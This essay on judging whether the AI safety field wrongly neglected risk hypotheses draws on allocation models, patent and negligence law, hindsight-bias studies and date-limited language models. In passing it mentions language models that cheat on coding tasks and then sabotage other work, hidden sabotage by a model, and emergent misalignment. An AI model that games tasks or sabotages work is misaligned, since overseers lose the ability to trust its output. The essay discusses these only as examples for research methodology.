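Suppose two hypotheses have weights of 0.97 and 0.03. The minor one might have about 1/32 the weight of the major one because it is a quarter as likely, a quarter as harmful, and half as easy to do anything about. In a field of *N* people, 0.03 × (*N* + 2) − 1 of them should study the minor hypothesis. This number is negative until the field has about 31 people, so nobody in a smaller field should study it. The number rises to about 2 in a field of 100 and about 29 in a field of 1,000.

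These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the weights or the returns. They also depend on people being able to split their time. If each person must work full time on a single hypothesis, the first person should move to the minor one when the field reaches 47 people.

Neglecting the minor hypothesis can therefore be right in a small field and wrong in a large one, even if the evidence is the same. In a field of 10 people, the first person to study the minor hypothesis would add less than a quarter as much as the tenth person studying the major one. In a field of 1,000, the first person to study the minor hypothesis would add about 21 times as much as the thousandth person studying the major one.

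The loss from ignoring the minor hypothesis is also greater in a larger field. A field of 100 people that ignores it does as badly as if it had divided its effort well but lost one or two people. For a field of 1,000, the equivalent loss is about 71 people.

AI safety has grown through this range. If one person cost $70,000 a year, which is a guess, the $1.75 million spent in 2014 would have paid for 25 people, too few to assign anyone to a hypothesis with a 3% weight. By 2016 the field's $6.6 million would have paid for about 94. Of the roughly 1,100 people working on AI safety in 2025, about 32 should have been studying such a hypothesis. If the field ignored it from 2014 to 2025, that was a mistake in 2025 but not in 2014.

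A field usually has many minor hypotheses, and neglecting all of them is harder to defend than neglecting any particular one. Suppose a field of 100 people has one major hypothesis with a weight of 0.70 and ten minor ones with a weight of 0.03 each. Each minor hypothesis should get only about two people, but together they should get 23. A historian who finds that nobody studied one of them has found only a small misallocation, but if nobody studied any of them, the field misplaced almost a quarter of its effort.

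### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

The threshold of 31 is sensitive to the assumed returns to research. The table shows what happens to the minor hypothesis when those returns change and the weights stay at 0.97 and 0.03.

| How returns behave | Field size at which it first deserves anyone | People out of 100 | People out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, as above | 31 | 2 | 29 |
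| Logarithmic, but falling off ten times more slowly | 313 | 0 | 21 |
| The first five people on the minor hypothesis achieve nothing | 184 | 0 | 34 |
| Kitcher's curve, with half the possible value coming from the first seven people | 35 | 33 | 483 |
| Square root of the number of people | any size | 0.1 | 1 |
| Increasing without limit | never | 0 | 0 |

Setup work makes a big difference. If five people must first build tools and learn the subject, a field should leave the minor hypothesis alone until it has about 184 people, and then put about nine on it at once. The effort of one part-time enthusiast would be wasted. A medium-sized field that ignored a hypothesis therefore has a good defence, provided the setup work was really necessary.

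Kitcher's curve levels off at a maximum. With the numbers in the table, a few dozen people can do nearly everything worth doing on the major hypothesis, so a large field should send almost half its people to the minor one. On this assumption, a field of 1,000 that put only 29 people on the minor hypothesis would have neglected it.

Square-root returns matter because Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic law to fail at the very beginning and end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a relationship closer to a square root in new scientific fields, at least when counting first-rate contributors. With these returns, the minor hypothesis always deserves some attention, but even in a field of 1,000 people, only one should study it.

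There is little evidence that returns to research increase without limit. If they did, everyone should work on the best bet forever. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) compared the size of British university research groups with their quality scores in the official 2008 assessment. Quality per person rose with group size up to a point, then levelled off or rose more slowly. Kenna and Berche call half that size the critical mass, and consider groups below it vulnerable. The critical mass was two or fewer in pure mathematics, about 6 in applied mathematics, 13 in physics and 20 in the medical sciences. Computer science had three candidate figures, between about 6 and 25. They concluded that new staff do the most good in medium-sized groups, not in the largest.

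These data describe departments rather than worldwide research on a question, and good groups may grow because they are good. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later account of the theory, also acknowledges that several citation-based analyses found no critical mass. But if a new topic needs between 2 and 25 people to get started, the start-up row of the table is more realistic than the first row.

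The calculation also assumes that work on one hypothesis doesn't help with another. Peirce pointed out that when one kind of knowledge can replace another, each deserves less investigation. For example, a reliable way to detect hidden sabotage by an AI model would help whether the model was acting on its own or for a person who had tampered with it. A field that worked on detection because it worried about models acting on their own neglected the tampering hypothesis less than it appears from its publications.

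Despite these differences, a growing field should put more people on the minor hypothesis in every case but the last. A critic can rely on that conclusion without trusting any of the numbers, and should be suspicious of a field that grew from 30 people to 1,000 without reconsidering what it had left out.

### When waiting is the better choice

A field may also leave a hypothesis alone because later work would be much better. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see its form or know what would help, a problem the philosopher Toby Ord called "nearsightedness" in a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project. A person who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may later discover that another part of AI was more dangerous, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord would blame this person for being "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck",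 not for failing to know the future.

Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while recruiting people, raising money and working out which direction to take could be worth ten times as much as they would be later. These estimates depended on the forecasts of the time. In a survey of 174 experts that Ord cites, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, so Ord expected most of the danger to be 25 to 35 years away. Anyone judging these estimates now must set aside how quickly AI advanced in the following decade and ask whether the forecast was reasonable in 2014.

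Waiting also has drawbacks. Some research has to be done in sequence because each stage needs the results of the one before, and adding people at the end doesn't make up for a late start. Ord calls this "serial depth" and was less sure of it than of the other considerations. Ord also thought that some early research was necessary to discover whether a risk was credible, and to make the subject respectable enough for academics to join. Researchers who put off most work on a hypothesis may therefore still need to do a small, early investigation.

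Studying a risk early can be worthwhile even when the work is very inefficient, because the danger may arrive before anyone can do better work. Suppose that 100 people will study a hypothesis once good tools exist, that work done now is a tenth as useful as theirs, and that there is a 20% chance that the danger arrives before they start. With logarithmic returns, one person who starts now adds about 2.5 times as much as one extra person who joins the hundred later. Under the same assumptions, starting now is better whenever the chance of an early danger is above about 8.5%. But if useful tools don't exist yet and work done now would be useless, waiting is better at any probability.

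This is why a single best guess about timing isn't enough. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can predict precisely when AI will transform the world, and that a community should choose its whole portfolio of work to account for this uncertainty. A field that planned only for its median forecast, and did no work that would be useful if AI arrived in half that time, made a mistake it could have avoided at the time.

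A newer reason to wait is that future AI systems may do much of the research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses the view that people will do most of the important safety work at "crunch time", and that today's work is marginal. It says this view has some logic, but suggests that people who express it may have run out of ideas. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* argues for preparing now, because fitting new tools into real projects takes time. It quotes a scenario from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which he calls quite optimistic, where AI speeds up research threefold for a year and then tenfold for another year. Delays, safety precautions and other difficulties could still take away half the benefit.

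Some preparations also have a deadline that comes before the danger does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of space. A country with a temporary lead in technology could claim resources beyond Earth and make its lead permanent, so countries have to reach an agreement before any of them has the lead. Similarly, early choices about protocols and laws still shape the internet. Researchers who had good reason to expect such a deadline had a weak excuse for putting off the study of a risk.

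Research may not be the best response to a plausible risk. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, an essay from 2026, makes this argument about problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their developers intended, and considers pausing AI development as an alternative. A community might take a hypothesis seriously but publish little about it because its members are lobbying or negotiating, and measuring neglect by counting papers would miss that work.

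### Should a field discount what it can't analyse?

Many AI risk hypotheses rest on analogies and arguments about systems that don't exist yet, which makes them hard to analyze. This difficulty affects the four estimates differently, so it isn't by itself a reason to mark a hypothesis down.

The difficulty of analysing a risk isn't a reason to lower its probability. Suppose a field starts by giving each of several dangers a 10% chance. Good analysis would cut the figure to 1% in nine cases out of ten, and raise it to 91% in the tenth. The field soon analyses the easy ones, and most of them fall to 1%. The hard ones stay at 10%, so researchers end up worrying most about the dangers they understand least. Each estimate is right on the evidence available, though the pattern can look like a fondness for vague fears. Once the hard cases have become clear, someone looking back should expect to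 find that most of those dangers weren't real, which doesn't show that it was foolish to worry about them.

The opposing view is that the probabilities mean too little to act on. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that governments have to choose among speculative dangers and give little attention to some, such as alien invasion. In a survey shown in titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

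A range that wide makes the allocation rule less reliable. The value of research is proportional to the weight, so a field that is unsure of the weight should use its average. If the weight is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the average is about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the higher figure. The people with the highest estimates would then decide where the effort goes, even if their estimates are the least well supported. A field can correct for this by asking for the reasons behind the high figure and giving it less credence if they are poor.

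Unreliable estimates are also a bigger problem for some decisions than for others. A guess too weak to justify a law restricting an industry may still justify paying three people to investigate for a year, since that costs little and may improve the guess.

Difficulty limits how much research can help. If no achievable result would change what people do, more research on the hypothesis is not worth doing. The field should treat this as low tractability, not also as evidence that the hypothesis is unlikely. "We can't tell whether this is true" and "this is probably false" are different reasons for neglect, and only the first gets weaker when better methods become available.

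### Telling a priority from a blind spot

Historians rarely have the estimates they would need to calculate anything, so they must look for signs of how a field made its choice, and each of these signs can mislead.

It is a good sign if someone weighed the hypothesis in writing before the cutoff, because it is then hard to claim that nobody had considered it. The AAAI panel did this for loss of control. The Future of Life Institute describes a project by Cotton-Barratt that set out to model priorities for AI safety work as a whole, allowing for uncertainty about which scenarios will occur and for diminishing returns.

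Small groups settle a lot in conversation, and a field of ten people can't write down why it rejected each of 200 ideas. A lack of written reasons is much stronger evidence against a field of 1,000. An organisation can also list a danger in every report out of habit, without ever considering moving anyone to work on it.

Specific reasons for leaving a risk unstudied are better than vague ones. From "We can't test this until models can write working code", a later reader can learn what would have changed the researcher's mind, and when. They can't learn that from "too speculative", which is an especially weak reason from people whose own work is speculative. Specific reasons are evidence that people thought about the question, but they can still be mistaken. The geophysical case against continental drift was specific and apparently rigorous, and it was wrong. Vague reasons can also accompany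 good decisions. Duerr and Fischer point out that decisions about what to pursue legitimately rely on analogies and rules of thumb, so an experienced researcher may have sound judgement but explain it badly.

Another clue is whether research effort changed when the evidence did. If people said they were waiting for capable models but ignored the hypothesis for years after such models existed, their stated reason probably wasn't the real one. A growing field should also reconsider the hypotheses it set aside, even without new evidence, because it has the capacity to study more of them.

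A historian should allow time for people to retrain and for grants to run out before calling a response slow. A quick response doesn't prove that researchers were tracking the evidence, because they may have been following money or fashion.

The most demanding test is whether the work a field preferred was better by the field's own criteria. If the field said it chose problems that were severe, neglected and possible to work on, a historian can score the neglected hypothesis and the preferred projects on those criteria, using estimates from before the cutoff. The historian should compare the hypothesis with the weakest projects the field staffed, since those are the ones it would have given up to study the hypothesis. Defenders tend to compare it with the field's best work instead, which would score higher than almost any alternative.

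This test can be unfair to the field, because someone who knows which projects failed can easily pick a weak one. It can also be too lenient, because the field's criteria may contain the assumption in question. Suppose a field scores every danger by how much it would matter if a single AI system became far more capable than people. A harm that many ordinary systems cause together will always score badly, so the field will overlook it even if it applies its written criteria consistently.

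## How can we establish what was knowable at the time?

Estimates from before the cutoff are fair only if they rest on what people could have known then. Critics often settle this question by calling a danger "knowable", a word with three meanings.

### Three meanings of "knowable"

"Knowable" can mean that the evidence existed somewhere, perhaps in a company's internal memo or a thesis nobody read. It can also mean that the group in question could have obtained the evidence, or that the group could have drawn the conclusion with reasonable effort. Anyone who calls neglect unreasonable has to establish all three. In the Duluth trial, for example, a retired dock inspector remembered loose boats, but the city could have learned about them only by finding the inspector and asking.

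People can miss a conclusion because they lack data or because they haven't made the inference. Evans's team discovered emergent misalignment by experiment, and someone thinking hard in 2015 could at most have guessed at it. By contrast, if somebody finds a counterexample to a published theorem after ten years, everyone who had read the flawed proof already had all the information needed to spot the mistake.

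Researchers have a good excuse for lacking data as long as nobody could collect it affordably. Once they could fine-tune a capable model for a modest fee, data on emergent misalignment became cheap, and they lacked a reason to collect it. If researchers had the evidence but missed what it implied, they have a good excuse only if the inference was hard. The best sign of how hard it was is how many people with the same evidence made it.

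### Reconstructing the choice

A historian should first write the hypothesis in words that someone could have used at the time. In 2009, for example, someone could have worried that a learning system that finds a loophole in one task will look for loopholes in others, but not that a language model that cheats on coding tasks will sabotage other work. The older wording must still be specific enough to be wrong, or much of the literature will seem to anticipate it. The historian should also settle the wording before starting to search, to avoid adjusting it to fit whatever turns up.

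The next step is to set the evidence cutoff. For a single decision, this is the day people made it, which may be months before they published anything. If a field never made one definite decision, the dates when it committed money and people, such as yearly grant rounds, can serve as cutoffs.

The historian then collects dated texts, forecasts and grant records. Texts show who had the idea. Forecasts, such as the expert survey that Ord relied on in 2014, show what people assumed. Grant records show what else the money could have paid for. Rejected applications are especially useful because the published literature mostly contains funded work.

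Ordinary web searches are a poor way to establish what was knowable at the time. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" and asked for pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Search engines rank old pages with present-day software, so a search for early warnings will put the ones that later became important at the top. Dates are unreliable too, because people edit web pages without changing the publication date. Paleka and colleagues recommend simple word-matching searches or a fixed collection of text with reliable dates. For a small field, a historian can also read everything that appeared in one place, such as every post on a forum in a given month, and use archived copies of pages.

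Two people who search separately can estimate how much they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 relevant documents and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's documents. If that person also found half of all the relevant documents, there are about 20 in total. The two lists cover 16, so about 4 are still missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate will be too low if both searchers look in the same obvious places.

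In this material, the historian looks for **contemporaneous dissent**, meaning objections or warnings that state the hypothesis and are dated before the cutoff. Statements by people who didn't know each other are the most valuable, because they suggest that the evidence, rather than luck, led people to the hypothesis. The historian has to check that the statements are independent, and counts two researchers as one source if they had read the same blog post or had the same supervisor.

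People who don't know the outcome should then rate the evidence. This is hard to arrange in AI safety, but partial ignorance is achievable. The historian can prepare files on twenty hypotheses from the same year, including some that came to nothing, and recruit judges from neighbouring fields who don't know which ones researchers later took up. Judges who saw only one file could guess that its hypothesis had turned out to matter. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a visitor from 2035 who asks you to predict whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor can already grade your answer, the correct answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040. Paleka and colleagues also found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in a set that other researchers had written from later news, because the questions contained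 clues to the answers. The files therefore need the same length, style and level of detail, so that differences between them don't hint at the outcome.

For each hypothesis, the judges estimate how much one more researcher would have added. They should see the reasons for doubt as well as the warnings. Wide disagreement among them is useful because it suggests the neglect was defensible.

Finally, the historian repeats the exercise with later cutoffs and new judges, who also learn how large the field was at each date. If one judge in ten would have assigned someone to work on the hypothesis in 2013, half in 2017 and nine in ten in 2021, then neglecting it was reasonable in 2013, debatable in 2017 and hard to defend by 2021.

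### Changing as little of history as possible

A claim that a group could have known something is a claim about a history that didn't happen. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out tests for such claims in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), a collection on international relations. A good counterfactual states exactly what changes and what follows, and it alters as few established facts as possible. The principles that connect the change to the result must be compatible with each other and with the change. They should also fit established theory and statistics, and imply something researchers can check in the real world.

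One claim is that safety research would have had a ten-year head start if AI researchers had taken deep learning and its dangers seriously in 2009. This assumes that thousands of people changed their minds at once. Taking deep learning seriously would probably also have led researchers to build powerful models sooner, and the head start might have disappeared.

A better counterfactual is that if the AAAI panel had asked for one funded project on loss of control, a research group would have started work by 2011. This changes one paragraph of the panel's report. It assumes that funders follow such panels' recommendations, which a historian can check by finding out what happened to the panel's actual request for more research on verifying complex systems.

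A critic who strictly follows the rule about small changes may conclude that nothing could have gone differently, because small changes usually have small effects. Removing a shared blind spot is also a large change by definition, since the blind spot is a habit of a whole group. It helps to look for the smallest change that would have led the field to take up the hypothesis. If one more reader of an available paper would have been enough, the field came close and individuals could have made the difference, but it makes little sense to blame individual researchers if the change required was a different system of funding.

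### What patent courts have learned

American patent courts have dealt with a similar problem for more than a century. An inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. As Karshtedt (2021) explains in *Nonobviousness*, courts must judge obviousness as of a particular date, which under the current statute is the application's effective filing date.

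In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court told courts to establish what earlier work contained, how the invention differed from it, and how skilled an ordinary worker in the field was. Courts may also consider indirect evidence, such as whether others had tried and failed. Some lower courts later required evidence that something had taught, suggested or motivated the new combination. The Supreme Court rejected that as a fixed requirement in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), because ordinary workers have some creativity. By the same reasoning, a historian of AI safety needn't find a paper that states the neglected hypothesis outright. Two well-known papers that led to it when read together may be enough.

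The verdict depends heavily on how much creativity the judge assumes. In *Cycles of Obviousness*, Holte and Sichelman (2019) found that rulings of obviousness increased substantially after *KSR*. The law professor Gregory Mandel argues in *The Non-Obvious Problem* that the test is indeterminate, partly because courts have never defined the baseline of ordinary skill. "A well-informed, careful group" is just as vague until the historian decides which journals the group reads and how many hours it can spend on an unfamiliar idea. The historian should decide both before looking at the case.

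Indirect evidence can help show what was knowable. In 1897 a court upheld a patent on a simple sewing machine improvement because the manufacturers' many mechanics had not thought of it in 20 years. Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious After All*, quote the court's remark that the change "seems now to have been a very simple thing to do". Near-simultaneous invention suggests that an idea was within reach. In *Ecolochem v. Southern California Edison* (2000), the appeals court for patent cases called it strong, though not decisive, evidence of what ordinary workers could do.

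If several people who had never met stated a risk hypothesis within a year or two of each other, the inference probably wasn't very hard. If nobody stated it, the reason is harder to determine. Sewing machine makers stood to earn money from a better design, so their failure to find one suggests the problem was difficult. AI researchers had less to gain from identifying a new danger, and they may have shared an assumption that stopped them from looking, so their silence is weaker evidence of difficulty.

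Lunney and Johnson also discuss Judge Rich's suggestion in 1966 that courts imagine the inventor in a workshop with all the earlier work hanging on the walls. They insist that the walls include the unhelpful documents, because a handful of papers chosen with the answer in mind makes any invention look easy. The Supreme Court made this mistake in *Graham* itself, even though its opinion warned against hindsight. The case concerned a plow that worked better than its predecessors for reasons nobody fully understood at the time. Graham's lawyer later suggested that the shaft could flex more freely. The Court reasoned that a skilled person, "given the fact" that more flex was useful, would immediately see what to do.

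To measure the effect, Mandel had respondents read about a page on a technical problem and what people already knew, based on a real patent. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual lessons, and the patented answer was a ball with finger positions marked on it. The other was how to give a fishing lure a salty taste, and the patented answer was to put salt in the plastic.

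| Problem | Called a solution obvious without seeing it | Called it obvious after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to pitch | 24% | 76% |
| Salty fishing lure | 23% | 59% |

These gaps are larger than the one in the Duluth trial. In *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006), warning people about hindsight didn't help, and indirect evidence didn't eliminate the bias. But part of the gap may come from the study's design, because people who hadn't seen a solution had to imagine one before deciding whether it was obvious. Someone who couldn't think of one in a few minutes might reasonably say no. As in the Duluth trial, the gap doesn't show which group was right.

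Lunney and Johnson think patent law should use some hindsight. They argue that if an invention turns out to be hard, the inventor needs the reward of a patent to finish it, whatever anyone expected at the start. This argument is about incentives for inventors, and it doesn't show that a researcher's choice was careless.

### Looking through later spectacles

Negligence law limits liability to harms that a reasonable person could have foreseen. In the English case *Roe v. Minister of Health* (1954), the court judged a hospital by the knowledge available in 1947, when two patients were paralysed after a spinal anaesthetic. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Doctors learned of this danger from a textbook published in 1951. The patients lost, and Lord Denning said that the court "must not look at the 1947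 accident with 1954 spectacles". A hospital that did the same thing in 1954 would have been negligent.

Common practice isn't a complete defence, though. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried them, but Hand thought the whole industry might have lagged behind. "Everyone else ignored the hypothesis too" is therefore a weak defence if the evidence was available and checking it would have taken little effort.

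Courts have had to decide which evidence counts as available in product liability cases. European law excuses a manufacturer if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. In a 1997 case against Britain, the European Court of Justice held that knowledge counts only if it was accessible. Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court, contrasted research in an international English-language journal with research that a scholar in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal, which it would be unfair to expect a manufacturer to know about. By this standard, an AI safety paper in a leading ethics journal is clearly accessible, but an internal company document isn't.

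### How much is one warning worth?

Tesauro also thought that one isolated expert who considered a product dangerous made the risk foreseeable. This rule is sensible for companies that profit from a product and can insure against claims, but it is far too strict for judging research priorities. Suppose people in a field have voiced 1,000 speculative worries, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of resembling something the field later takes seriously. There is then a 99% chance that at least one will. Finding that worry shows little more than that someone had the idea.

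Early warnings are easy to misuse. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for spotting bias in news stories, lists quoting them selectively and leaving out the uncertainty of the time as a sign of hindsight bias. A critic who cites an early warning should therefore report what else the person who gave it warned about, and what equally qualified people thought.

A warning deserves more weight if it gave reasons that others could check and was specific enough to be proved wrong. It also matters who read it. If the people who set a field's priorities cited or discussed it, they clearly knew of the idea. If they then left the warning unanswered, a critic can reasonably ask why, especially if the field was large.

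Historians have an easier job when someone replied to a hypothesis at the time, because they can judge whether the reply was good. A poor reply that everyone accepted is better evidence of a shared blind spot than no reply, because it contains the assumption that people failed to examine.

### What did MIRI say about human values?

People may disagree about what a text meant even when its writers are still alive and willing to explain it. In 2007 the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a parable about an imaginary device that brings about whatever its user specifies. The user asks for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building but forgets to ask for her to be alive.

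In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that MIRI's researchers should now think one part of alignment, specifying human values in a form that a machine can use, is easier than they had thought. The language model GPT-4 generally did what people meant and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, so Barnett concluded that it was on the way to solving this problem. He agreed that making an AI care about what people want was a separate problem, and he didn't accuse MIRI of predicting that advanced AI would fail to understand what people want.

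MIRI's publications support both sides. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In 2017 he called the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because it follows its instructions literally, a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. Yet MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, warned that a system smart enough to work out people's intentions would still need to be built to pursue them. A few sentences later, it called writing those intentions out in full for a machine "implausible if not impossible".

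Replies to Barnett mostly defended MIRI against the accusation that Barnett hadn't made. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the 2007 essay, saying that critics were misrepresenting it and that its example wasn't about an AI. The note now appears under the essay's original title, which is a good reason to use archived copies. In a comment, Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone had asked in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict how people would respond to the burning building, the answer would have been "OBVIOUSLY yes".

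This may well be true, but it is a recollection of what someone would have said, and people misremember even their own written forecasts. The technical agenda is much better evidence for the same point because MIRI published it before GPT-4 existed. One reviewer of Barnett's post said that someone who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2024 would know their contents better than someone who read them in 2008 and relied on memory.

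The documents support Barnett's account of what MIRI claimed. MIRI did present specifying values as a hard problem, in addition to the problem of making an AI care about them. It is harder to say whether GPT-4 showed that specifying values is easier than MIRI had suggested, because that depends on whether a model's answers count as the kind of specification MIRI had in mind. Part of the disagreement also came from missing data. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early. Barnett guesses that they expected this to happen only when it was too late to help with alignment.

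Readers misunderstood Barnett's post even though Barnett repeatedly stated what it was not claiming. A year later, Barnett regretted the careless wording. If people can misread a heavily qualified essay within weeks, they can also misread a parable from 2007. Before searching old texts, both sides of such a dispute should agree on the exact claim and on what kind of sentence would count against it. They should also trust a technical agenda over a parable, and avoid describing an old argument in terms invented later.

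### Judges that have read only old text

The ideal judge of what was knowable at a given date would have read nothing written later. Researchers now approximate this by training language models only on text from before a chosen date. According to the survey of such models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the ChronoGPT family has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. A historian could ask each version the same question and see when the answers change.

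These models can pick up information from after their cutoff dates. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931 that still has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. Such information can come from misdated documents, modern introductions to old books, or the software used to read scanned pages, which sometimes inserts modern facts. Later training can also add modern habits. Levine and colleagues used a current model to grade talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after this training.

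Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) tested several such models on historical events. Talkie gave correct information about 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. On a stricter test, which also required the right year, the figures were 34.5% and 0.0%. Luo and colleagues' own model, TypewriterLM, scored at most 6.2% on earlier events in the strict test. They traced its apparent knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a journal that their filter had dated by its first year of publication.

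Low leakage is partly a sign of weakness, since a model that recalls little from before its cutoff will also recall little from after it. Even with a leakage rate below 1%, a single leaked document about the hypothesis in question could ruin a test of neglect. A model that can't recall most major events of its own period is also a doubtful guide to what an expert could have inferred. Models with recent yearly cutoffs are small, too. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest has 4 billion parameters, less than a third of talkie's size.

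Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a current model to answer as if it were, say, 2014 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when later events bear on the question only indirectly. Removing dates from the documents doesn't solve the problem either, because, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, the knowledge may already be in the model's weights. Published training cutoffs are a rough guide at best. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi had met in 2023. It denied knowing of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that it might have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

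It is hard to tell whether a model has inferred something or remembered it. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines this problem in models that read central-bank statements. A model given a statement from 2021 might predict inflation because of the wording, or because its training data included news from 2022. Outcomes varied too little within any one year to tell whether a model remembered individual quarters. A historian of AI safety has even less evidence, because each hypothesis has only one history.

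Date-limited models may be more useful for generating ideas than for judging past decisions. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people use talkie or a current model, and those who used talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral. The study didn't test hindsight bias, and the researchers stress that such a model doesn't establish what people of the period believed. Its answers reflect surviving text, in which a small field like AI safety in 2009 barely appears.

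The most informative way to use a model would be to give it only evidence from before the cutoff and ask what could go wrong. If it produced the neglected hypothesis, with reasons, and nobody could find a leak of later information, this would be good evidence that the inference was possible at the time, though not that a busy researcher should have made it. If the model failed, the historian would learn very little, because a better model or a competent person might have succeeded.

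## How often do neglected ideas prove right?

The fact that people could have inferred a danger at the time doesn't prove that they should have studied it, because they could have inferred many other dangers too. A critic also needs a **base rate**, which is how often something happens in a relevant class of cases, in this case how often neglected ideas turn out to deserve attention.

### Two hundred hypotheses and room for twenty

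Suppose a field faces 200 risk hypotheses. Ten are important, meaning that later evidence will vindicate them. The field has enough people to study 20, and it picks six of the important ones and 14 others.

| | Important | Not important |
|---|---|---|
| Studied | 6 hits | 14 false alarms |
| Not studied | 4 misses | 176 rightly set aside |

A **hit** is an important hypothesis that the field studies, a **miss** is an important one that it neglects, and a **false alarm** is an unimportant one that it studies.

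Of the 180 hypotheses the field left alone, only four, or about 2%, mattered. Years later, a critic sees those four, because people are now talking about them, and forgets the 176 that came to nothing. The critic can truthfully say that the field missed 40% of the important dangers. But studying those 180 hypotheses in random order would have taken about 36 studies on average to find the first important one, nearly twice the field's capacity.

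This field chose very well. If it had picked its 20 hypotheses at random, it would have got one important hypothesis on average, and its chance of getting six or more would have been below 1 in 10,000. The number of misses alone doesn't measure how well a field chose, because a field with perfect judgement but room for only six hypotheses would also have missed four.

The 2% depends on how many hypotheses were important. If 40 of the 200 had been important and the field had chosen only important ones for its 20 places, it would still have missed 20, or one in nine of the 180 unstudied ideas. The example therefore doesn't show how often neglected ideas prove right in practice.

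### What changed between rejection and acceptance

People who defend a neglected idea like to cite continental drift. Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, and most geologists rejected it for decades, partly because of the geophysical objections that Kitcher describes. Surveys of the ocean floor in the 1950s and 1960s did much to change their minds. Researchers found stripes of rock magnetised in alternating directions, with matching patterns on both sides of the underwater ridges. This made sense if new sea floor was forming at the ridges and spreading outwards.

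The theory that geologists eventually accepted also differed from Wegener's. Wegener thought the continents pushed through the ocean floor, which geophysicists had good reason to doubt. In plate tectonics, the continents and the ocean floor move together. A geologist who spent little time on continental drift in 1930 lacked the best evidence for it, so its later acceptance doesn't show that the geologist was careless.

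Neglected ideas sometimes gain attention because their audience changes, even without new evidence. *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) describes a 1986 paper by the physicist Larry Romans about a model of supergravity. Nobody but Romans cited it for ten years, and then it received 64 citations in four years because string theorists had rediscovered the phenomenon it described. Joseph Polchinski wrote the first paper by someone else to cite it. One of his colleagues remembered Romans's work, probably because it came from their own institute.

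We hear these stories because the ideas succeeded, so they can show how vindication happens but not how often. To get a base rate from continental drift, a historian would need a list of all the theories that had similar standing among geologists in 1930, including the ones nobody has mentioned since. Counting only the famous successes could also miss ideas that were right but never rediscovered.

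### Papers that nobody cited for years

Citation databases include failures as well as successes. When Van Raan's group evaluated scientists' research, the scientists sometimes claimed that nobody cited them because they were ahead of their time. Van Raan used a citation database to check this claim. He calls it the "Mendel syndrome", after Gregor Mendel, whose discoveries about plant heredity went unappreciated for 34 years.

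Van Raan found that 48 of about a million articles published in 1988, or about 1 in 21,000, averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received more than 20 citations in the next four. With looser thresholds, he could find 100 to 1,000 such "sleeping beauties" for each year of publication. By the equation he fitted to the data, requiring twice as many citations after the revival reduces the number of sleeping beauties about a hundredfold.

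A million articles is too large a denominator for judging neglect, because it includes articles that people cited immediately. If half the articles were ignored for ten years, the rate among the ignored ones would be about 1 in 10,000.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that such papers are far from exceptional. They scored 22.4 million papers without setting any threshold. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and measured how far below the line it fell in between. If *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t* and *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line, the score is

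*B* = sum of (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) ÷ max(1, *c*ₜ), from publication to the best year.

A paper with steadily rising citations scores 0. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 20 in a single year scores 90, which puts it in the top 1%. The highest score was 11,600, for a 1906 paper on adsorption that became popular around 2002.

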